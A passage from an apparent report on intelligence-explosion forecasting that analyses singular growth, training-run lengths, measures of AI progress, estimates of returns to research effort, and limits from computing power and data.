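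For singular growth, the rounds themselves have to shorten. Solomonoff's model from 1985 shows how, with the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's example of AI researchers whose speed keeps doubling. Computing speed has been doubling every two years, and AI now takes over the work of keeping that up, so each doubling halves the time to the next. The doublings take

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

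and computing speed reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec later found that the speeds need not double with each generation. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If they are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the total time has no limit. Ord generalises this into a theorem that growth is singular if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

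The condition on gains is surprisingly weak, since they can shrink to a half, a third, a quarter of the first one, and so on, and still add up to infinity. Whether an explosion is singular therefore depends almost entirely on whether the rounds can keep getting shorter. Ord considers it highly unlikely that their length could be brought arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects an explosion, if there is one, to be super-exponential but not singular.

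### How far training runs can shrink

Training takes up much of the generation time for a new large model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put a leading training run at about three months, with one to two years between major releases. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commentator gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs, but infers from public information that only five to six months separated two of OpenAI's large models in 2026.

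Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. This is more a choice than a technical necessity, because labs have used their extra computing power to train bigger models instead of shortening runs. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, but Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft data centre could do 23 runs of that size in a month.

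Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) estimate in *The longest training run* that a training run isn't worth extending beyond 14 to 15 months, because one that starts later with better chips and algorithms would outperform it. Epoch AI has since lowered that limit to about 9 months.

The reasoning also implies that faster progress would give labs a reason to shorten training runs, as Eth and Davidson argue in more general terms. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of $q$ a year. A run of $T$ years has to start $T$ years before that date and use the technology available then, so its useful computation is proportional to $Te^{-qT}$, which is greatest when $T = 1/q$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, which makes $q$ about 1.4 and the best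 length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about 32 days.

Eth and Davidson also suggest ways around the delay. Some improvements don't require a new large model, such as better prompts, short periods of extra training, or better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). Researchers might also learn to modify parts of an existing model directly. A lab can also use part of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, the lab could cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

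Forethought's paper on retraining estimates how much retraining would reduce the acceleration. By its rough central estimate, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, the lab also has to halve the length of its training runs, which takes one more doubling of software, so the pace doubles after about six. The growth exponent in the power law falls from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is a small reduction, and progress still accelerates. But if the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, needing an extra one would halve the acceleration.

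The delay matters more if full automation arrives before labs have shortened their runs. Forethought modelled this case in a spreadsheet that starts with progress about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity. The rows with stronger feedback also start with faster progress.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
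|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Long training runs roughly triple the time an explosion takes, and Forethought concludes that one in under ten months is unlikely unless runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. If automation came gradually, labs would have time to shorten their runs, so a slower start could lead to a steeper rise later.

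These calculations assume that labs can keep spreading a run over more chips, and Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if they can't. They also assume that runs can shrink without limit. Eth and Davidson write that runs "could eventually approach zero duration", while Ord expects every kind of loop to have a minimum duration. An AI can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is a small part of what makes it good at research, so that loop would probably soon run out of improvements. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. A minimum of a few days for large models would still allow extremely fast progress, so the disagreement is mostly about how the rise ends.

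### From acceleration to plateau

If no doubling of computing speed in Solomonoff's example could take less than three months, the doublings would take 24 months, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the first four would predict infinite speed at month 48. Speed would be 32 times its starting level by then, and would rise 16-fold every year after that.

Ord thinks a real explosion could well follow this pattern. At first, people do all the research and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes on more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. When the rounds reach their minimum length, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided each round improves AI by a constant percentage. If each round added a constant amount instead, ability would rise in a straight line. Finally,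 ability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

In this sequence, the super-exponential stretch begins as soon as AI shortens the rounds, so its start isn't tied to human-level ability. Full automation comes near the end of that stretch, when the growth rate is already close to its highest.

A steep curve can still have a low ceiling. An explosion might stop at the best that today's kind of neural network can do, or at what the available training data can teach, though people often assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself. Ord adds that flaws in the AI that began the climb could stall it even earlier, so two explosions might end at very different levels.

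### How the choice of measure changes the shape

The same progress can look steep on one scale and gradual on another. If a chess program gains 50 points a year on Elo, the usual rating scale, its rating rises in a straight line, but its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially, by 33% a year.

The choice of scale affects whether an AI meets the sustaining threshold, which is defined by a rising percentage growth rate. If ability $A$ grows at a rate of $A\log A$, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the AI meets the threshold. But the logarithm of ability grows only exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, so the same AI doesn't meet the threshold on that scale. Algorithmic efficiency avoids much of this problem because its doublings have a definite meaning, unlike doublings on a general scale of intelligence.

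Whether growth is singular depends less on the scale, because if either a quantity or its logarithm reaches infinity, the other does so on the same date.

Two measures of the same progress can show curves of different steepness when one of them has a natural maximum. Suppose an AI makes mistakes at random, on average once every 100 hours of work. It then has an even chance of finishing a 69-hour task without a mistake. If it makes a mistake once every 1,000 hours, that task length rises to 693 hours, and if it never makes one, the length is infinite. Over the same range, the AI's chance of working for an hour without a mistake rises only from about 99% to 100%.

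METR's time horizon works in much the same way. It is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability, at any length, on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. Such an AI could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples, remembering what it learned last week or coming up with original ideas. The horizon also measures task length rather than speed, so it can rise without shortening the rounds of research. In practice, the tests can only measure horizons up to a limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put its Claude Mythos Preview model at "at least" 16 hours, near the most that METR could measure without new tasks.

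A disagreement in late 2026 shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first and longest stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity, a closely related measure, fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist treating perplexity and loss as equivalent, although loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm makes little difference here, because the yearly fall in perplexity itself rose from about 2% to about 14%.

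What the measure leaves out makes a much bigger difference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability. The commentator nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), places the break in OpenAI's trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024. So OpenAI's acceleration appears more than a year later on one measure than on the other, although each is accurate for what it measures.

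### Judging from a short stretch of the curve

Suppose everyone agreed on a measure, and it rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This is faster than exponential, but Ord shows that it need not be singular. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, ability after $t$ months is roughly

$$A(t) = e^{0.05t^{2}}$$

This is finite on every date but very steep. Compounded month by month, ability would be 1.7 times its starting level after three months, about 310 times after a year and 80 million times after two years.

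Other curves fit the same three months. If the growth rate in month $t$ is $1.53\tan(\pi t/48)$, the first three months give 10.0%, 20.1% and 30.4%, which nobody could distinguish from 10%, 20% and 30% with the measures now available. After a year, the growth rate is 153% a month on this curve and 120% if it has kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, which is still not very different. But at month 24 the tangent curve's growth rate and ability both go to infinity. A curve that levels off in the fifth month could match the first three just as well.

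More precise data would help distinguish a steep curve from a gradual one but would not settle the question, because the integral test covers the whole curve, including levels that no AI has reached. Ord accepts that the local slope is evidence. An explosion is more likely if the elasticity of progress to ability is above one over some range, and less likely if it is below one. Near the borderline, though, small measurement errors change the forecast completely. He would also consider whether the elasticity is rising or falling and how much further the generation time can shrink. Labs already know their current generation times, and he suggests that governments might require labs to report them.

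The same caution applies to a single break in a trend. According to nostalgebraist, the growth rate of the leading score on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024 and was about constant both before and after. A one-off improvement in method would produce this pattern. In the months around the break, it would have looked the same as the start of a continuing acceleration, and only later data could distinguish the two.

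For many practical purposes, the speed of progress over the next few years matters more than whether growth is singular or merely steep. In Ord's last example, research speeds up once and does not accelerate further. If AI made research ten times as fast and the feedback did nothing more, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Algorithmic efficiency that had been tripling every year would then double every 23 days and rise about 59,000-fold in a year. This would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, even though the curve is exponential both before and after the change. A rival lab three months behind the leader would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress, and safety researchers whose own work had not sped up would have about five weeks to do what they once had a year to do.

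## Estimating the returns to research effort

Researchers can estimate $r$, the returns to research effort, before AI takes over the research, because people have been improving AI software for years. On a steady path, $r$ is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Most of the disagreement is about how to measure efficiency and effort.

Tadepalli made the newest estimate, in October 2026. The measure of progress is how much less computing power AI needs each year to do a fixed task equally well. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Pooling this with three slower estimates based on training gives 2.5-fold, or 1.33 doublings a year. The measure of effort is the number of staff at leading labs, which has grown about 2.4-fold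 a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing one by the other gives

$$r = \frac{1.33}{1.24} \approx 1.07$$

So each doubling of effort has brought slightly more than one doubling of efficiency, which puts $r$ just above one, the threshold for a self-sustaining speed-up. The 95% range for $r$ is 0.45 to 2.52, and using the science-question figure alone would have given an estimate of 1.36.

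*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this division the "naive method" and recommends it only for rough estimates. It can mislead when $\lambda$, the exponent for duplicated effort, is small, because efficiency then responds slowly to a change in staffing. Suppose that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, so the true $r$ is 1, and that a field's staff and efficiency have both been growing by 22% a year. If the staff then starts doubling every year, efficiency grows by only about 28% a year over the next three years, and the naive method gives an $r$ of 0.36. Lab staffing rose sharply after ChatGPT, so recent estimates could be too low for this reason.

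The alternative is to fit Jones's whole equation to the data. The equation has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of efficiency at different dates. For most areas of AI, researchers have had only one number, the average growth rate over several years.

### Chess and four other fields

The best early data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Erdil and colleagues converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Using data from 2013 to 2024, they estimated $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold of one, but not by enough to rule out a value above it.

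They also estimated $r$ for four other fields. Their central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints). Each estimate combined one average growth rate and a count of the authors publishing in the field with a deliberately vague starting assumption about $r$. Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, gave the chess result more weight than the other four because its data were much better. It concluded that an $r$ above one was plausible for software but that the evidence wasn't strong. Estimates of $r$ for the whole US economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

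Erdil and colleagues also report that often no available measure of effort explains the record of progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. The naive method still produces an estimate in such cases, but the data give little reason to believe that the measured effort caused the progress.

### Estimates for AI research

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson of Forethought started from the image-recognition estimate of $r = 1.4$, which covers 2012 to 2022 and has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. They raised it to account for two kinds of progress that the data leave out. Gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding, which multiply with those from better training methods, might double $r$, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of computers stops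 growing. These adjustments are informed guesses, and together they affect the result more than the initial measurement does.

Later that year Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose figures Chan and colleagues use, made new estimates for three areas of AI. They kept the earlier statistical method and measured research effort by the number of published papers. They took the efficiency trends from earlier work, which covers 2012 to 2023 for language models.

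| Source | Field | Measure of effort | Central $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | Tests of changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Forethought | Image recognition, before adjustments | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
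| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Leading labs | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Each of these ranges includes 1 except the range for language models, the most relevant field, and the lower end of that range is only just above 1. The ranges for the three areas also rest on the assumption that papers are a fair measure of research effort.

### Flaws in the data

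A count of papers in one field misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models commonly use "residual connections", which let information skip past layers of a neural network, and that idea owes a lot to image recognition. Counting only a lab's staff has the same flaw, since labs draw on academic research. If academic effort has grown more slowly than lab staffing, total effort has also grown more slowly than measured, and $r$ is higher than estimated. If all the relevant effort had doubled once a year instead of 1.24 times, Tadepalli's estimate of $r$ would be 1.33. But outside ideas may often fail at the scale on which leading labs work, in which case the narrower count is more accurate.

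Estimates of progress disagree even more. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.5-fold, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for everything labs do to improve their software. If effort triples each year, $r$ is about 0.4 using the first figure and 2.1 using the second.

Some of the measured progress may come from larger computers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when it doesn't. Chan and colleagues point out that because computing power and software grew together, some gains attributed to researchers may have been impossible on a fixed set of machines. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured progress towards a fixed level of performance,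 which leaves out methods that help only at larger scales, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Using OpenAI's figure would reduce the estimate of 1.4 to about 0.8, moving it from above one to below one.

The estimates also rely mostly on data about how efficiently models can be trained, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can be run. More efficient training lets a lab build a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that added capability is worth. If having more researchers can't make up for less talent, it may be worth more than the standard model assumes, which would make the effective $r$ higher.

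Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply after automation. Economists have tested Jones's equation on economies whose research effort and technology grew by a few percent a year, not on a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so with infinitely many of them it predicts infinite progress immediately. In practice, some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next ones. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell that caps what a sudden increase in researchers can achieve at a given level of software, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

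### Counting computers as part of the effort

Measures based on staff or papers leave out the computing power that researchers use. Ho and Whitfill tried including it, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's staff doubled 1.23 times a year and its computing power 1.88 times, while the training efficiency of language models doubled 1.59 times. Measured against staff alone, $r$ is about 1.3. But OpenAI spends roughly two thirds of its research money on computing power, and if it spends that money well, two thirds is also the right weight for computing power in research effort. The total effort then doubles 1.66 times a year:

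$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1.88 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.23 \approx 1.66, \qquad r = \frac{1.59}{1.66} \approx 0.96$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that $r$ is exactly 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple every year. Total effort then triples whatever the weights on staff and compute, so $r$ is $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$. The result is near 1 because labs have added staff and computers about as quickly as their algorithms have improved. It is less precise than it looks, since published estimates of staff growth range from twofold to threefold a year. If staff only doubled and had a weight of one third, $r$ would be 1.14.

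These figures describe the years before AI did much of the research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than before. But labs don't publish how much they spend on running AI for internal coding, so outsiders can't tell how much weight to give it in an estimate of research effort.

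An $r$ of one is also not enough for software to accelerate by itself if the estimate counts computers as part of research effort, because only the labour part can keep rising once the stock of computers stops growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates fall below one when labour has a weight of one third, though this depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

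### From r to the pace of progress

Suppose that AI does all the research and that $\beta$ is one, so each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard. The growth rate of efficiency, $A$, is then proportional to $A^{r-1}$. After ten doublings, when efficiency is 1,024 times its starting level, the growth rate has fallen to a quarter of its initial value if $r$ is 0.8, risen fourfold if $r$ is 1.2, and risen about 500-fold if $r$ is 1.9. All three values of $r$ are well within the published ranges.

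But $r$ alone doesn't determine these figures. With $\beta$ at one, $\lambda$ has to equal $r$, so an $r$ of 1.9 means doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 3.7 times as fast. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, doubling their number should less than double the rate of discovery. The table shows how much the figures change if $\lambda$ is 0.6 instead and $\beta$ is adjusted to keep $r$ the same.

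| $r$ | Pace after ten doublings, $\beta = 1$ | Pace after ten doublings, $\lambda = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 times | 0.35 times |
| 1.2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1.9 | 512 times | 7 times |

This matters for Chan and colleagues' projection that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three areas, which gives a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01, or an $r$ of about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from the recent pace of one doubling in training efficiency every 4.5 months. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

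Ho and Whitfill themselves call exponents above one on research effort unrealistic. They hope that the data determine the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ better than either exponent alone. A well-determined ratio would be enough to tell whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. If $\lambda$ were 0.6 and $r$ stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 20 doublings and just over three years.

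The projection also assumes that $r$ stays constant and that neither computing power nor data limits the research. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate speed-up from adding millions of AI researchers.

### How large a software-only acceleration could be

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put that first-day jump at the centre of Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They imagine a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This gives it 900 times as much research labour, so the starting point is far beyond human parity. Computing power stays fixed from then on. The simulations depend mainly on three quantities:

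- The initial speed-up in software progress, which they put between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The room left for improvement, between 6 and 16 factors of ten in efficiency. They expect $r$ to fall steadily to zero as software approaches this limit.

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold because the researchers duplicate work and compete for the same computers. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply about 10. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easier improvements.

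For $r$, they start from the image-recognition estimate and adjust it in five steps.

| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, as measured | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompts add more | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
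| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The estimate uses 2. With the remaining steps unchanged, $r$ would have been 1.0 using 1.7, or 1.5 using 2.5.

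The limit on software is even more speculative. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, so just matching people would be a 10,000-fold gain. Their range for this gain is 100-fold to a million-fold. They then add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, because a brain has few years to learn, spends much of that time on irrelevant material, and can't share what it knows directly with other brains.

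Davidson and Houlden's simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress fits into one year, and about a 40% chance that it fits into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% for one year and 10% for four months. A "year of progress" means a recent year's gains from software and computing power together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of those gains to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

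The 60% is separate from the probability that the feedback sustains itself, meaning that $r$ starts above one, which the paper also puts at about 60%. If the initial speed-up is eightfold and the pace then stays constant for a year, that year brings eight years of software improvements, or four years of AI progress, without any further acceleration.

In the median case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback adds little. Software first doubles in about 11 days, and the next doubling takes only about 3% less time. $r$ has fallen to one by the time software is a sixth of the way to the limit on a logarithmic scale, and progress slows after that. The feedback matters much more in the simulations that fit ten years of progress into one year, which typically require both a high $r$ and a distant limit.

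Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers. It leaves out pauses for safety checks, growth in computing power, and the discovery of a radically better kind of AI. They conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without such a discovery.

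### Experiments that could narrow the range

Better measurement of the rate of efficiency progress would help most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software progress can sustain its own acceleration, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

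Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of the historical record will settle the matter and propose experiments instead. One experiment would separate the effects of better training data and better algorithms by changing one and holding the other fixed. If most past progress came from better data, they would think a software-only explosion less likely, although AI might also learn to produce better data.

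In another experiment, a lab would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements each group found. If the groups with small budgets did nearly as well, a fixed stock of computers would be less of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of human researchers.

A third kind of experiment would test new algorithms in small training runs and then in successively larger ones, to see whether the methods that perform best at small scale still do so at larger scales. If they do, AI researchers could learn a great deal from cheap experiments. But confirming this at the scale of the leading models requires a training run of that size, which only a handful of companies can afford.

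## Checking for limits from computing power, data and narrow skills

An $r$ above one means that extra research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding ideas, but other limits could still make the speed-up less steep. A lab could run short of chips or data, and AI may be good at improving only some parts of an AI system. Long training runs and tasks that only people can do could also slow research.

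### Chips for experiments

Researchers mostly test an idea by training a model with it. If a lab's AI workforce grows a thousandfold but its stock of chips doesn't, most of the new researchers may have no chips to test their ideas on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to an acceleration driven by software alone.

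How much the shortage matters depends on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, as when careful thought about one experiment saves running ten careless ones. They are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, like drivers and lorries. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to the other when its relative price falls by 1%. Inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above one and complements if it is below.

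The table shows how much research effort grows when a lab gets more AI labour but no more chips, if the two inputs start with equal weight.

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times | 320,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for acceleration in each case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If $\sigma$ is above one, acceleration still requires the usual $r > 1$. If $\sigma$ is exactly one, $r$ times labour's weight in research must exceed one. If $\sigma$ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. A fixed human staff could then set off the explosion without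 any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They then tried to estimate $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58, so labour and computing power look like strong substitutes.

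But an experiment close to the size of a leading model needs more computing power every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of such experiments a lab could run instead of its raw computing power. They got a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

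The two answers differ because, relative to wages, the price of a computation fell while the price of a frontier-size experiment rose, as training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Over the same period, labs spent a falling share of their money on staff and a growing share on computing. Labs that spend a growing share on computation as it gets cheaper are substituting it for staff. But if the share spent on experiments grows even as they get more expensive, labs probably can't replace them with more staff.

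Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the lab used for training. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, and they warn that it could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. The estimate based on raw computing power has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. It also drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of chip prices, which would make the inputs weak complements.

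The usual reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and more research could plausibly improve the methods.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed reduction in the size of experiments only raises the limit on progress. A lab that can run 1,000 useful experiments instead of one can still get stuck at 1,000. For research to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, so that runs a ten-thousandth of the full size become informative, then runs a hundred-thousandth of it. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they increase the effective computing power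 of the experiments and the final training run equally.

How far thinking can replace testing also depends on whether similar ideas tend to have similar value. Cunningham (2025) observes in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that AI would be no help if the value of every idea were an independent random draw, because testing one idea would reveal nothing about the others. If similar ideas do tend to have similar value, a good enough researcher can skip most of the tests. The success of small-scale extrapolation suggests that this is at least partly true of AI research.

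### Algorithms that need large computers

Some of the most valuable past discoveries would have looked modest in small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements less than doubled efficiency. In very small runs, all the changes they tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one piece at a time.

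Much of the missing progress appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and modern transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they required better predictions. Extrapolating to the 2023 training budget implied by the trend among notable models, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer gave a 352-fold gain by itself. A better balance between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that they can reconstruct. For someone training on a small budget, the whole period may have brought only a 20-fold gain, which is less than chips gained in ten years of Moore's law.

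So an old discovery can keep producing "algorithmic progress" for years without any new ideas. If a lab trains the same modern design every year on a larger computer, the design's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If the computers stopped growing, the 63% would fall to zero, however many AI researchers the lab had.

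Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version. Let $T$ be training compute and $A$ the quality of the algorithms, and suppose capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T$ at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further has no effect until the lab gets more chips. If $T$ then doubles and better algorithms are already available, capability jumps to 40,000. If research worked this way, automating it on a fixed stock of chips would bring a burst of progress, then a plateau, then a jump when new data centres opened.

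Cunningham and colleagues also reply that labs may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they knew they would soon have larger ones. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, labs would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the changes that worked equally well at any scale added up to less than a tenfold gain, which isn't encouraging, but the best-funded researchers weren't looking very hard for such changes.

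The 352-fold figure also rests on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only about 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the study covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models. Fogelson, a co-author, adds that the study measures how well models predict text, which isn't a simple guide to how well they do useful work. He also says the study doesn't claim that better data must account for the progress it leaves unexplained.

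### How much of the progress was data

Others do credit data with much of the progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters call all progress that computing power doesn't explain "algorithmic progress", and that a large part of it comes from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, even though their designs and training methods are almost identical. He attributes the improvement almost entirely to data that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test. He admits that he is arguing from experience in the field and presents no detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise says "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because better data also reduces the computing power that training needs.

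Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains came from. Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

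This supports Millidge for small models, but the ratio may not hold for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so removing junk from its training text helps it a lot, while a large model can train on a lot of junk without much harm. Patel and Han also think better designs contributed mainly by making huge training runs possible, which an experiment with small runs can't show.

If data did drive much of the progress, a shortage of data could limit the acceleration. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting more carefully from a fixed stock can help only so much. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Labs already pay experts to write examples and build practice environments, but Millidge doubts that they can affordably cover every human skill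 this way. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

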